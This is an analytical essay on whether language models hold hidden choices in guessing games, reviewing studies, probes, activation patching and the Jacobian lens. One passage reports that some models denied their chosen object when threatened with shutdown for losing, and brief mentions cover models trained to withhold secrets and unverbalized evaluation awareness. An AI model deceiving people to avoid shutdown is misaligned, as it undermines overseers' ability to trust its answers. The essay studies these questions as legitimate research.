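At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely answer, so even a weak favourite is named every time. Suppose a deferring player gives 7 a probability of 28% and each of the other nine numbers 8%. It names 7 when the user asks which number it has, but when the user asks "is it 7?" in another copy of the conversation, it says no, because there is a 72% chance that the number isn't 7. The two copies contradict each other even though no randomness was involved.

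If 7 has more than 50% of the probability, the likelier answer to any yes/no question is the one that is true of 7. Each answer rules out other numbers and makes 7 more likely, so all later answers fit 7 too. At temperature 0, this player passes every fork test and behaves exactly like a player who wrote down 7 at the start. To tell them apart, we would have to intervene on the activations at "I have one".

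In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's secret choice through a game. The model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects. After every turn, they asked the model in a fork, a separate copy of the conversation, for the position of its choice in the list. Most of the models ran at temperature 0. In nearly every game the reported choice changed at least once, even for models whose yes/no answers never conflicted. They conclude that the models' internal beliefs drift.

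Shkolnikov objects that a choice has to exist before it can drift. In his own version, the answers also wandered when he only told the model to choose, but the drift fell to essentially zero when he stated in the prompt that the secret choice was item 8. His objection seems right, but the drift may also show that the model is not an ideal deferring player. When such a player gives an answer, the remaining numbers all gain probability by the same factor, so its most probable number can change only if the answer rules out the old one. If a model moves from one number to another while both still fit, the questions themselves must have changed which number it finds more probable. Luo and colleagues' formal definition of drift describes this case, although their drift rate counts every change, even when an answer has ruled out the old number.

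In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) copied a game once for each remaining object and asked the model "is your selected object …?" about a different object in each copy. They ran the models at temperature 0 and counted a model as deceptive if it answered no every time. No model did so in neutral games. When the prompt threatened the model with shutdown if it lost, Qwen-3-235B answered no every time in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

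In a silent game, that pattern would be poor evidence of lying. A player that defers its choice among four equally likely fruits gives each a probability of 25%, so at temperature 0 it denies all four without having chosen any. Marioriyad and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their prompt makes the model write its selected object in every reply. Their result is therefore about whether a model stands by a choice it has written down, not about a hidden value. But their measure counts only the yes/no answers, so it can't distinguish a model that lied from one that wrote a new object in one of the copies and truthfully denied the old one.

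### Has a model at temperature 0 chosen when it says "Ready"?

Contributors to an online forum have disagreed about a similar game, in which the user tells ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and reply only "Ready", then asks yes/no questions. Some thought the number would emerge during the questions. One of them agreed that models normally choose nothing at "Ready" but made an exception for temperature 0.

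The best argument for the exception is that nothing random happens after "Ready" at temperature 0. If the model also writes the guesser's questions, the text so far determines the rest of the game, including the number the model finally names. Anyone with a copy of the model could run the game to the end and see that number.

The best argument on the other side is that the questions usually come from a user, so the final number may depend on what the user asks, even though the model's state at "Ready" does not. A player that gives 7 a probability of 28% answers 7 if the user asks for the number straight away. If the user first asks "is it 7?", it answers no and ends up with another number. A number that depends on later questions can't have been fixed before them. One contributor added that a model without private state would need a distribution over numbers that questions alone didn't change,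 and doubted that any training would produce one. That doubt is reasonable, though a number stored in the activations would avoid the problem.

Another contributor thought the question unscientific, because neither side could prove its case as long as the answers were right. Neither side can prove its case from a single transcript, but forks can distinguish some of the possibilities.

The argument from determinism also proves too much. If "already determined" meant "already chosen", the model would have chosen its number as soon as the user sent the prompt, before it wrote "Ready". In the version where it plays both sides, it would also have chosen all the guesser's questions by then. Temperature 0 fixes the model's answers to every possible series of questions. If one number fits all those answers, it is fair to say that the model behaves as though it had chosen that number, and the choice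 is text-determined. If no number fits them all, the model had no number when it wrote "Ready". A later contributor tested this with a Mistral model at temperature 0, using two copies of a conversation that differed only in the first question after the model said it had chosen. The model's answer put the number above 50 in one copy and at 50 or below in the other.

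## What do guessing games show about silent choices?

Guessing games show fairly clearly that most chat models from 2024 and early 2025 don't answer as though they had chosen a number, even when the conversation contains a line in which they claim to have one. The games are much weaker evidence that a language model can't keep a hidden value, although Huang and colleagues conclude this in the largest study of such games. They used 17 models and three games. They revised their paper in January 2026, but their newest models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, and developers have released several generations since.

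### Asking about every number

The first game is a forked dialogue with 2,000 branches. Every branch opens with the same two lines, both of which the researchers wrote. The user asks the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it, and the assistant replies that it has thought of one. The user then asks whether the number is 7, or one of the others, and the model answers yes or no. Huang and colleagues asked about each number 200 times at temperature 1. If P(n) is the share of "yes" among the replies about the number n, the model's score is

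S = P(1) + P(2) + … + P(10).

A person who picks a number in each game and answers truthfully would score about 1, because exactly one of the ten questions has the answer "yes" for any number. Most of the models scored close to 0. The counts in the table follow from the scores, since each "yes" adds 1/200, or 0.005, to the score.

| Model | Score | "Yes" replies out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 0 |
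| QwQ-32B | 0.005 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 | 6 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.045 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 | 41 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 0.465 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 | 128 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.980 | 196 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 | 217 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 1.195 | 239 |

The seventeenth model, o1-mini, has a printed score of −0.005. A sum of probabilities can't be negative, so this is probably a misprint for 0.005, which would mean the model answered "yes" once.

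Bad luck is unlikely to explain the zeros. A model with even a 0.15% average chance of saying yes would have only a 5% chance of giving 2,000 replies without a yes. Huang and colleagues infer that these models never thought of a number. They also consider whether the models lied, but find this unlikely because models generally follow instructions.

But a model could also get a low score by following instructions. The user has asked it not to say the number, and a truthful "yes" to "is it 7?" would reveal the number. A model that held 7 and took the request literally might therefore answer "no".

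A bias towards "no" would have the same effect. An ideal deferring player says yes to each number with probability 10%, so its odds of yes to no are 1 to 9. If the model is overconfident and the gap between the two tokens' scores is twice as large as it should be, the odds become 1 to 81, the probability of "yes" falls to 1.2%, and S falls to 0.12. If the gap is three times as large as it should be, S is about 0.01. So a model with a sensible spread over the ten numbers can still have an S near 0 if it exaggerates how unlikely each number is.

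| Player | "Yes" to 7 | "Yes" to each other number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 7 and answers truthfully | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Holds 7 and denies it to keep the secret | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Defers, with all numbers equally likely | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Defers, with 7 as a favourite | 28% | 8% | 1 |
| Defers, with the gap between "yes" and "no" doubled | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.12 |

A score of 1 doesn't prove a choice either, since two of the deferring players in the table reach it. The comparison to people is also flawed. A person chooses afresh in each game, so their choices would spread over several numbers across hundreds of games. The model's 2,000 branches all share the same text up to the question, so a silent commitment should produce nearly all "yes" for one number and nearly all "no" for the other nine. The score doesn't capture this difference, because it adds the ten shares together. LLaMA-3.1-8B's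 0.98 could come from 98% on a single number, which would fit a commitment, or from 9.8% on all ten, which would count against one. GPT-4o's 1.085 must include "yes" answers to at least two different numbers after identical text, because no number can contribute more than 1.

Huang and colleagues repeated the game with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and other upper limits on the range. Their results make GPT-4o's good score look like an accident.

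| Highest number allowed | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2.180 | 1.600 | 0.920 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.005 |

With three numbers to choose from, the model said yes to about 73% of the questions. With two, it denied both numbers every time, which is the best evidence in this game that its answers don't follow any chosen number. Overconfidence can't easily explain the denials, since an unbiased deferring player would give each number a 50% chance and have no preference to exaggerate. Secrecy remains possible, but a model hiding its number would be unlikely to say yes so often with three numbers. The answers seem to depend on how the range is worded, and the score happens to be close to 1 with seven numbers and with ten.

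The prewritten line creates a further difficulty for models that write hidden reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Such a model could normally pick a number in its reasoning before replying, but here no reasoning precedes the reply. When the model starts reasoning about "is it 7?", the conversation contains a claim that it has chosen a number, but no number. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how it would play if it wrote its own first reply. For a model without hidden reasoning, it makes no difference who wrote the line, because the same tokens give the same activations.

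### The preference for seven

The models said yes most often to 7. In the wider ranges, GPT-4o rarely said yes, but when it did, the number often ended in seven, such as 17 or 37. Psychologists have long known that people share this preference, and Huang and colleagues take the models' preference as a sign that a model that hasn't committed to a number falls back on what people usually say.

That may well be true, but a preference for 7 fits a silent commitment just as well, because a choice determined by the text could easily be a number that people often pick. The preference does show that a model can produce a correct-looking 7 without having kept a number, which matters for the third game.

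### One object and 250 questions

In the second game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant or smaller than a soda can. Huang and colleagues took the comparisons from 60 reference objects, which they had ranked by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A trial ended at the first contradiction or after 250 questions. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its trials, most often after 20 to 30 questions. GPT-4o finished 27 of its 200 trials without a contradiction. In the rest, it most often failed after 30 to 40 questions.

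In theory, a player with an object in mind needs one comparison per question, however long the game has lasted. A player without one has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. Frequent contradictions in a long game would therefore suggest that the player has no object in mind.

The control experiment undermines this reading. GPT-4o still passed only 21% of trials when the prompt restated the object at every step, and 27.5% when the prompt also supplied the rankings of the reference objects. The model did not have to remember the object in either condition, because it was in the text, yet it contradicted itself in more than 70% of trials. Most of the contradictions in the original game could therefore arise in a model with perfect memory. If the first control condition also had 200 trials, the model passed 42 of them, compared with 27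 in the original game. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty.

Even a small chance of contradiction at each question can also add up to a large risk over 250 answers. If that chance is always e, the model passes with probability (1 − e)^250. The real risk surely varies over a game, but the formula gives a rough average.

| Condition | GPT-4o's passes | Average risk per question |
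|---|---|---|
| Object never stated | 13.5% | 0.80% |
| Object restated at every step | 21% | 0.62% |
| Object restated, with rankings | 27.5% | 0.52% |

Stating the object lowers the risk by less than a quarter. The remaining risk may come from the comparisons themselves. An object such as "a ball" or "a table" has no definite weight, so two reasonable answers can conflict. Density and hardness account for 93 of GPT-4o-mini's 200 failures but only 53 of GPT-4o's 173, which looks more like a difference in knowledge of materials than in memory.

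Passing the game wouldn't show that the model had chosen an object either. Each failure in the results involves only one property, so a player could pick a place in each of the five rankings separately and stick to it, even if that described something longer than a football field and lighter than a coin. Also, 60 reference objects and two directions allow only 120 different questions, so a full trial must repeat some, and the model can copy its earlier answers to those from the transcript.

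GPT-4o did much better in the games of Luo and colleagues, where another language model judged its answers and found no contradictions. The prompts listed the ten candidates and, for objects, the attributes that counted as true of each. A game with ten candidates also needs far fewer than 250 questions. How often a model contradicts itself depends heavily on how long the game is and how vague the questions are, even if its memory stays the same.

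### A card trick without cards

The third game is the mind-reading trick with four numbers. One example run starts with 3, 8, 5 and 1. For some steps, the script randomly chooses how many numbers to move or remove. In this run, it chooses two to move in the second step, one to move in the fifth and two to remove in the sixth.

| Instruction | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Repeat the four numbers | 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 |
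| Move the first two to the end | 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8 |
| Insert the first three anywhere in the middle | 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 |
| Set the first number aside | 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 (and 8 set aside) |
| Insert the first number anywhere in the middle | 5 1 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Remove the first two | 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 1 3 8 5 3 |
| Remove the second number and move the first to the end, four times | 8 |

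After the repetition, any two numbers four places apart are equal, and moving numbers from front to back preserves this. The fourth and eighth numbers therefore match. Putting the first three somewhere in the middle brings the fourth to the front and leaves the eighth at the back. The player sets the front number aside, and the next two steps leave the back one in place. Huang and colleagues prove that the final counting then removes everything except the back number, whatever amounts the script picks. The user then asks for the last remaining number and the number set aside, and a trial succeeds if the two match.

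Eleven models gave scorable answers without writing out any reasoning, with success rates from 0% to 26% over 150 trials each. LLaMA-3.1-405B did best, followed by LLaMA-3.1-8B at 13.3%, and the other nine averaged 2.6%. (The paper prints 5.7% for two models with 7 successes out of 150, which should be 4.7%.) Step-by-step prompting raised most of the ordinary models that completed the task to between 17% and 33%, although GPT-4o-mini stayed at 3.3%. Among the models that reason at length before replying, o3-mini succeeded in 96.7% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 100%.

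Huang and colleagues gave a guessing baseline of 10% in the first version of their paper, which is right for a player that draws both numbers independently and evenly from 1 to 10. If a player instead draws each number k with probability q(k), the two match with probability Σ q(k)². For a player that picks 7 half the time and the other nine numbers equally often otherwise, this is 28%. A player with a strong favourite could therefore reach the best direct score, 26%, by guessing. A player that kept its four numbers but lost track of the steps, and then named two of the four at random, would score 25%.

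A model could pass every time by guessing, because it gives both numbers in one reply and can write any number first and then repeat it. Most of the models instead tended to name two different numbers. GPT-4o-mini had no successes in 150 trials, and a player with a 10% chance on each trial would do that badly less than once in a million attempts. The models presumably gave different numbers because a number set aside and a number left over sound like two different things. This tendency would lower the score whether or not there was a list.

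The proof also implies a shortcut that the paper doesn't mention. The number set aside depends only on the original four and on how many numbers the player moves in the second step. If the player moves one, the first of the four is set aside. If the player moves two, it is the second, and so on, with five leading back to the first. In the run above, the script moved two, and the result was 8, the second number. A model that had kept its four numbers could use this rule to find the result without following the other steps.

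Many of o1-mini's and o4-mini's successes were probably guesses that happened to agree, unless these models filled their lists with sevens. The script moves one to seven numbers, so if it picks evenly, each of the first three positions comes out in 2/7 of trials and the fourth in 1/7. A player with four different numbers, always including 7, would therefore finish with 7 in at most 29% of trials. The answer was 7 in 66.7% of o1-mini's successes and 68.5% of o4-mini's.

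### What a mistake in the trick reveals

The first version of the paper reported much lower scores for the reasoning models and concluded that the task remained hard even with written reasoning. In its script, the assistant's prewritten line after the removal step gave a count that was one too high, and the final instruction required one removal too many. In the run above, the player would have had to remove five numbers from a list of five. The revised script fixes both errors.

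| Successes | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven models answering directly | 116 of 1,650 (7.0%) | 94 of 1,650 (5.7%) |
| o1-mini | 25 of 150 | 75 of 150 |
| o3-mini | 3 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| QwQ-32B | 45 of 150 | 135 of 150 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59 of 150 | 150 of 150 |

The two versions may differ in other ways, so the correction may not explain the whole change. But these four reasoning models did badly when the steps didn't work and well when they did, as we'd expect of a player that carries out the steps. The models that answered directly did about equally badly both times, which suggests that they weren't carrying out the steps.

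Huang and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' success to the written list, which replaces a hidden one. But a model that writes out its steps also doesn't have to make every change within its layers, so we can't tell from the gap between direct and written answers whether the model lacked a hidden list or had too few layers to work on it. A useful control would put the four numbers in the prompt and still require a direct answer. If a model failed that too, we could learn nothing about its memory from its failure in the secret version.

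DeepSeek-R1's perfect score is also the clearest case of a deferred choice in these experiments. The script supplies the line "I've got 4 numbers", so the model writes no reasoning at that point. It first reasons after the last question, when it can make up four numbers, follow the instructions and report the result. It could therefore succeed in all 150 runs without having chosen any numbers by the time the scripted line appeared.

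GPT-4.1 often declined to play, responding that the numbers were missing from the prompt. They were in fact missing, so this response would be correct if the model had made no silent choice, but Huang and colleagues count it as an error.

### A number with a public clue

Hoza (2025), in *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different design. The model is asked to think of a number between 100 and 1,000, apply a simple multiplication or addition, and announce only the result. It answers up to nine yes/no questions (eleven for GPT-3.5), such as "is the number greater than 700?", and then reveals the number and the calculation. A game counts as correct if the number and calculation fit the announced result and all the answers.

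Across tens of thousands of games, GPT-4o was correct 49% of the time on average, GPT-4o-mini 45%, GPT-3.5 32% and GPT-4 21%. Hoza had expected accuracy to collapse after five to seven questions, but it didn't, though with some prompts it fell steadily as the number of questions grew. Accuracy also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A prompt to reason silently gave GPT-4o its best result, 65%, and GPT-4o-mini its worst, 18%.

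These scores are far above what random answers would achieve, but the public clue does little to narrow down the number. If the model announces 1,560, its number could be 390 (multiplied by 4), 520 (by 3) or 312 (by 5), and because the rules allow additions, every number from 100 to 1,000 fits some calculation. A deferring player can therefore wait until the end to pick a number that agrees with its answers and a calculation that fits. Failures are equally ambiguous, because a model can also fail by making arithmetic errors, disclosing the number early or refusing to reveal it. The model contradicts itself in the paper's own sample dialogue, where it says that the first digit of its number is even and then reveals 390.

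With the clue, the model writes the announced result itself, so random sampling could make both the result and a hidden number vary from game to game. Huang and colleagues' fixed opening lines rule out this variation. The score can't show whether any model does a silent calculation before announcing its result, because that is a question about the model's activations.

### From the answers to the hidden state

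Huang and colleagues conclude from their games that current models "lack the persistence of latent states", meaning they can't keep information in their activations from one turn to the next. The number game supports the narrower claim that several of these models made no silent commitment that guided their answers. GPT-4o, for example, denied both numbers when there were only two to choose from, which is hard to explain if it had silently chosen one and answered accordingly.

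None of the three games tests holding a hidden value on its own, so they don't show that language models can't do it. In each game, the model has to choose a value before it can keep it, and in the card trick it also has to transform the value. A model that could hold a number perfectly but never picked one unless it had to write it down would fail in the same way. The architecture also gives no reason to expect that models can't hold a value. Huang and colleagues suggest looking inside the models for an explanation.

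A training experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that treating a model's answers as evidence of a hidden state can be misleading. In separate copies of the game, they asked the open model Qwen-2.5-14B which of the ten candidates it had chosen, and trained it to keep the same probabilities over the candidates each time. Before training, the reported choice changed on 36.8% of turns, and afterwards on 14.0%. But the model's yes/no answers contained a contradiction in every game before and after training. When they instead trained it only to predict the replies to those separate questions, contradictions fell to 14.3% of games, while the reported choice still changed on 31.6% of turns. Judging by the percentages, there may have been as few as 21 games per condition, so the exact values are uncertain. If one hidden value had produced both the reports and the answers, making the reports steadier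 should have made the answers more consistent.

There is little evidence on newer models. Luo and colleagues included DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their tests, and in the number game Claude's reported choice changed after every question, although its answers never conflicted. Baldelli and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 host Hangman, and when they asked, it wrote that it had no specific word stored. Nobody seems to have published results for Huang and colleagues' three games on models released in 2026, so their scores come from models that most users have stopped using.

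## How can a hidden commitment be checked inside the model?

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can record its activations while it writes "I have one" and look for a number in them. They can also change those activations and see whether the model's later answers change. Showing that the model has made a silent commitment requires both kinds of evidence, because a silent commitment is by definition a value that is present in the activations and causes the answers.

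### Finding a number with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a model's activations. To build one for secret numbers, a researcher could record the activations at one position and layer in many conversations and train the probe to predict the number in each. If the probe also works on new conversations, the activations contain information about the number. Researchers usually prefer simple probes, such as a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each possible number. A more powerful classifier could compute the number from other information, in which case its success would be weak evidence that the model had computed it.

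Such a probe is hard to train in the guessing game because nobody knows the secret number or whether there is one. A researcher could train the probe on conversations in which the user assigns a number, then apply it to games in which the model is supposed to choose. If the probe failed there, the model might still have chosen a number but represented it differently from an assigned one. The researcher could instead train the probe on the number the model names at the end of each game, but then it could succeed even if the model chose nothing until the end. The wording of the prompt affects both the activations and the number the model tends to name, so the probe could learn to predict that number from traces of the wording.

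A model's favourite numbers also make a probe look better than it is. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, measured how Qwen3-4B, a small open model, divides its probability when openly asked for a number between 1 and 30. In one set of prompts, 17 received 79% of the probability given to valid numbers. A probe that ignored the activations and always predicted 17 would seem accurate on such prompts. The baseline for a probe is therefore the favourite number's share of the probability, rather than the one-in-thirty accuracy expected if every number were equally likely.

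A probe that meets this standard still shows only that the information is present. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that probing can't establish whether a model uses what the probe finds, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a case where it didn't. Six open models had to count items, and a linear probe could recover the running count from the last position of the prompt at every depth the researchers tried. When they moved the activation along the probe's direction to represent a different count, the answers almost never changed. Replacing the whole final-layer activation with one from another prompt did transfer the first token of that prompt's answer, even when the researchers set the probe's direction back to the old count, so the models were not using that direction to produce their answers.

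### Changing a number by patching

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the activation at a chosen position and layer with the saved one. The later layers then compute from the replacement. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, the first prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning and the second asks for only the answer. Runs of the second prompt with and without the patch use the same weights, and the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so any difference in the answer must come from the patch.

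Huang and Liu used interventions of this kind to study how a model picks a number. When they switched off a single neuron in Qwen3-4B, the share of replies that were 17 rose from 2% to 77% on new wordings of a request for a number from 1 to 40. In their most detailed example, the model normally answers the prompt with 17, written as two tokens, "1" and "7". When they increased the same neuron's activity at the last position before the answer, the model wrote 15 instead. They ended the edit before the model processed the "1", so the visible text was the same as in the unedited run when the model picked the second digit. The difference could reach that digit only through the stored keys and values. Huang and Liu traced part of the effect to these keys and values by replacing some of them, and replacing the output of one attention head at the "1" was enough to bring back 17.

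A change that appears nowhere in the text can therefore last beyond one token and alter a number. This is a modest result for the guessing game, because the researchers imposed the change, the number was not secret, and the effect had to last for only one digit. They had also selected the example. On a new prompt, the same edit shifted the probabilities, but the model still answered 17.

Another drawback of replacing a whole activation is that it transfers everything the activation contains. If a researcher moves an activation from one guessing game to another, it may carry traces of the prompt's wording as well as the number. A more specific test would change only the number.

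### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a tool that can both read and edit single words, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose someone slightly changes the activation at one position in layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final layer's activations at that position and at later ones. For a small change, the shift is roughly proportional to it, and a matrix called the *Jacobian* gives the proportions. The researchers average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

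J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts.

Here h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(l) h)).

The function norm rescales the result. W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, one fixed matrix replaces all the layers above l. The output ranks tokens by how much this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write them, now or later.

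The Jacobian is averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency with its use in that prompt. An activation that carries "spider" might make "8" more likely when the question is about legs and "silk" more likely when it is about webs. Averaging should largely cancel out these uses and leave the tendency to make the model say "spider".

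An older method, the *logit lens*, applies W directly to the activation, as if J(l) changed nothing. It works well in the model's later layers and less well in earlier ones. Another method, the *tuned lens*, trains a matrix for each layer to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the word the model is about to write. That would be a serious fault in the guessing game, because at "I have one" the model is not about to write its secret.

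The lens also gives every token a direction in the space of activations, namely that token's row of the matrix W J(l). To exchange one word for another, the researchers treat the activation as some amount of the first word's direction, some amount of the second's, and a remainder. They swap the two amounts. If V has the two directions as its columns, the amounts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the edited activation is

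h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two entries of c.

A made-up activation with three entries, h = (5.6, 0.8, 3), shows how the swap works. If the direction for "soccer" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "rugby" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h is 5 times the soccer direction plus 1 times the rugby direction, with a remainder of (0, 0, 3). Swapping the 5 and the 1 gives (4, 4, 3) and leaves the remainder unchanged. The pseudoinverse finds these two coefficients by accounting for the overlap between the directions. Projecting h onto the rugby direction alone would give 4 instead of 1, because 3 of that 4 comes from soccer.

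### Thinking of a sport

The experiment closest to the guessing game uses this swap. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" stood out in the lens at a late layer, and the model gave that answer. When the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby directions at every token position, the model named rugby instead.

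They repeated the experiment with fourteen categories, including languages, countries and animals. The lens usually ranked the candidate words in much the same order as the model's output probabilities, and the match improved in later layers. For the swaps, they chose target words at random from outside the model's ten most likely outputs, so each swap had to promote a word the model was unlikely to write. The target reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

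This result may be almost true by construction, because lens directions are defined as the ones that make the model output particular words. Adding the rugby direction should therefore make it output "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some connection of this kind, so they built concept vectors in another way. They took the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part that 16 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

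| What the swap exchanged | Share of the concept vector's variance | Target in the top five outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions of the two words | (not a concept vector) | 88% |
| Lens-aligned part of the concept vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | about 93% | 5% |

The researchers scaled all these edits to the same size, so size doesn't explain why the remainder failed. Even the remainder's 5% seems to have depended on the lens directions, since it fell to zero when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values at every position and layer.

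This comparison shows that a small part of the concept vector has most of the influence on the report. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the lens-aligned part is also the part that makes words more likely. Other experiments in the paper answer it better. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model's top answer changes from 8 to 6 when the researchers swap "spider" for "ant". Making the word "ant" more likely wouldn't by itself produce a 6. The researchers also swapped France for China in several prompts, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials of this second kind, across countries, months, animals and number words, the top answer fitted the new word 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap.

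### What the sport experiment leaves open

The model may not have chosen soccer when it "thought of" a sport. The reading comes from the colon, one step before the name, and by then a model that had chosen nothing earlier would also be settling on a word. The swap covers all positions, so it would change the answer whether the model was retrieving an earlier choice or making one at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues word their own conclusion to match, attributing the report to the workspace's contents "at the time of reporting". The model also had no need to keep the sport, since it named it immediately. A deferring player could produce every result in the table above. (Their tests of injected thoughts do confine an edit to the user's earlier message, but there the researchers supply the concept.)

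The paper also has an example of a word that is readable but unused in some tasks. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model reported that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A 7 in the lens at "I have one" could likewise be readable but have no effect on the answer to "is it above 5?".

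### What the lens can miss

In the trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the number words appeared most weakly in the lens, and swapping them worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small integers outside the lens directions, or that its representation of them may not line up with the directions for the number tokens. The lens can still detect numbers, since it showed 21 and then 42 as Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

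A model can even use a number that doesn't show up in the lens at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have had some measure of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A secret number might likewise appear in the lens only when a question requires it. So if the lens shows no number when the model says "I have one", that is poor evidence that the model doesn't have one.

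The lens covers only concepts that are a single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and in a model such as Qwen3-4B, which writes 17 as "1" and "7", 17 has no direction of its own. The readings are also mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or the layers contain nothing to read. The method averages and assumes small changes, so it only approximates what the later layers do. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the lens mathematically and conclude that its readings can be split into predictions of a few concepts over short horizons. If so, it may work worst on a secret that the model won't mention for another ten turns.

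A list of active words also doesn't show how the words relate. After the user asks "is it 4?", a 4 in the lens might be the secret, the guess or both. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested three models and found no sign that they use the part of the activations that the lens captures to determine which concept fills which role, though edits along the lens's directions did have a narrow effect on what two of the models said about roles. A LessWrong post, *Measuring activation control in LLMs*, suggests that a model that has to avoid mentioning bread may represent "avoid bread" in a different direction from "bread", so a probe or lens built for the ordinary concept could miss it. The same may well apply to a number that the model must keep secret.

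Outside researchers have started to use the lens on other models. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) fits the lens to Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with 1,000 short passages of Wikipedia text, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test of whether the lens can predict how a specially trained model behaves. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. None of these appears to repeat the sport experiment, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on Sonnet 4.5 without the weights. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses. One of them, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), is by Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the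 paper. Their response is closer to a review than a replication, because they wrote it while corresponding with one of the researchers, and the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

### A test for the number game

A decisive test would need to limit reading and editing to the point where the model claims to have chosen. No published study seems to contain the whole design below, but most of its parts come from existing experiments.

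The first step needs no access to activations. The researcher writes many slightly different openings and scripts the model's reply to each as "I have one." The openings have to differ because identical text would give identical activations, leaving nothing to compare. The researcher then copies each conversation several times and asks one question per copy, so the model can't take the number from an earlier answer. If the answers from a conversation's copies don't fit any single number, the model has no commitment that guides them, and the test can stop.

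If they do fit, the researcher decodes the number at the acknowledgement and writes down a prediction for each later question. The decoding should cover the end of the user's message as well as the reply, because the model can hold a secret before it starts to write. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that describes activations in words to study twelve models, each trained to know a secret word but withhold it. For one group of them, the secret appeared in the descriptions at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply.

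The decoder also has to work on a case where the answer is known. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) shows that a reading can fail badly for reasons unrelated to the model under study. It used an *oracle*, a second model that answers questions about the first one's activations, at positions where the first model had already written its answer. On the same activations, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when the question was "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 11 of 16 when the question was whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive".

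A suitable control for the number game would have the user assign the number and the model acknowledge it, then block all later positions from attending to the user's message. Those positions could then get the number only through the acknowledgement. If the decoder finds the number in the acknowledgement and the model still answers correctly, both the decoder and this way of storing the number work. Shkolnikov provides a baseline for the version without blocking, since his two models gave about 99.9% of their answer probability to a choice stated in the prompt.

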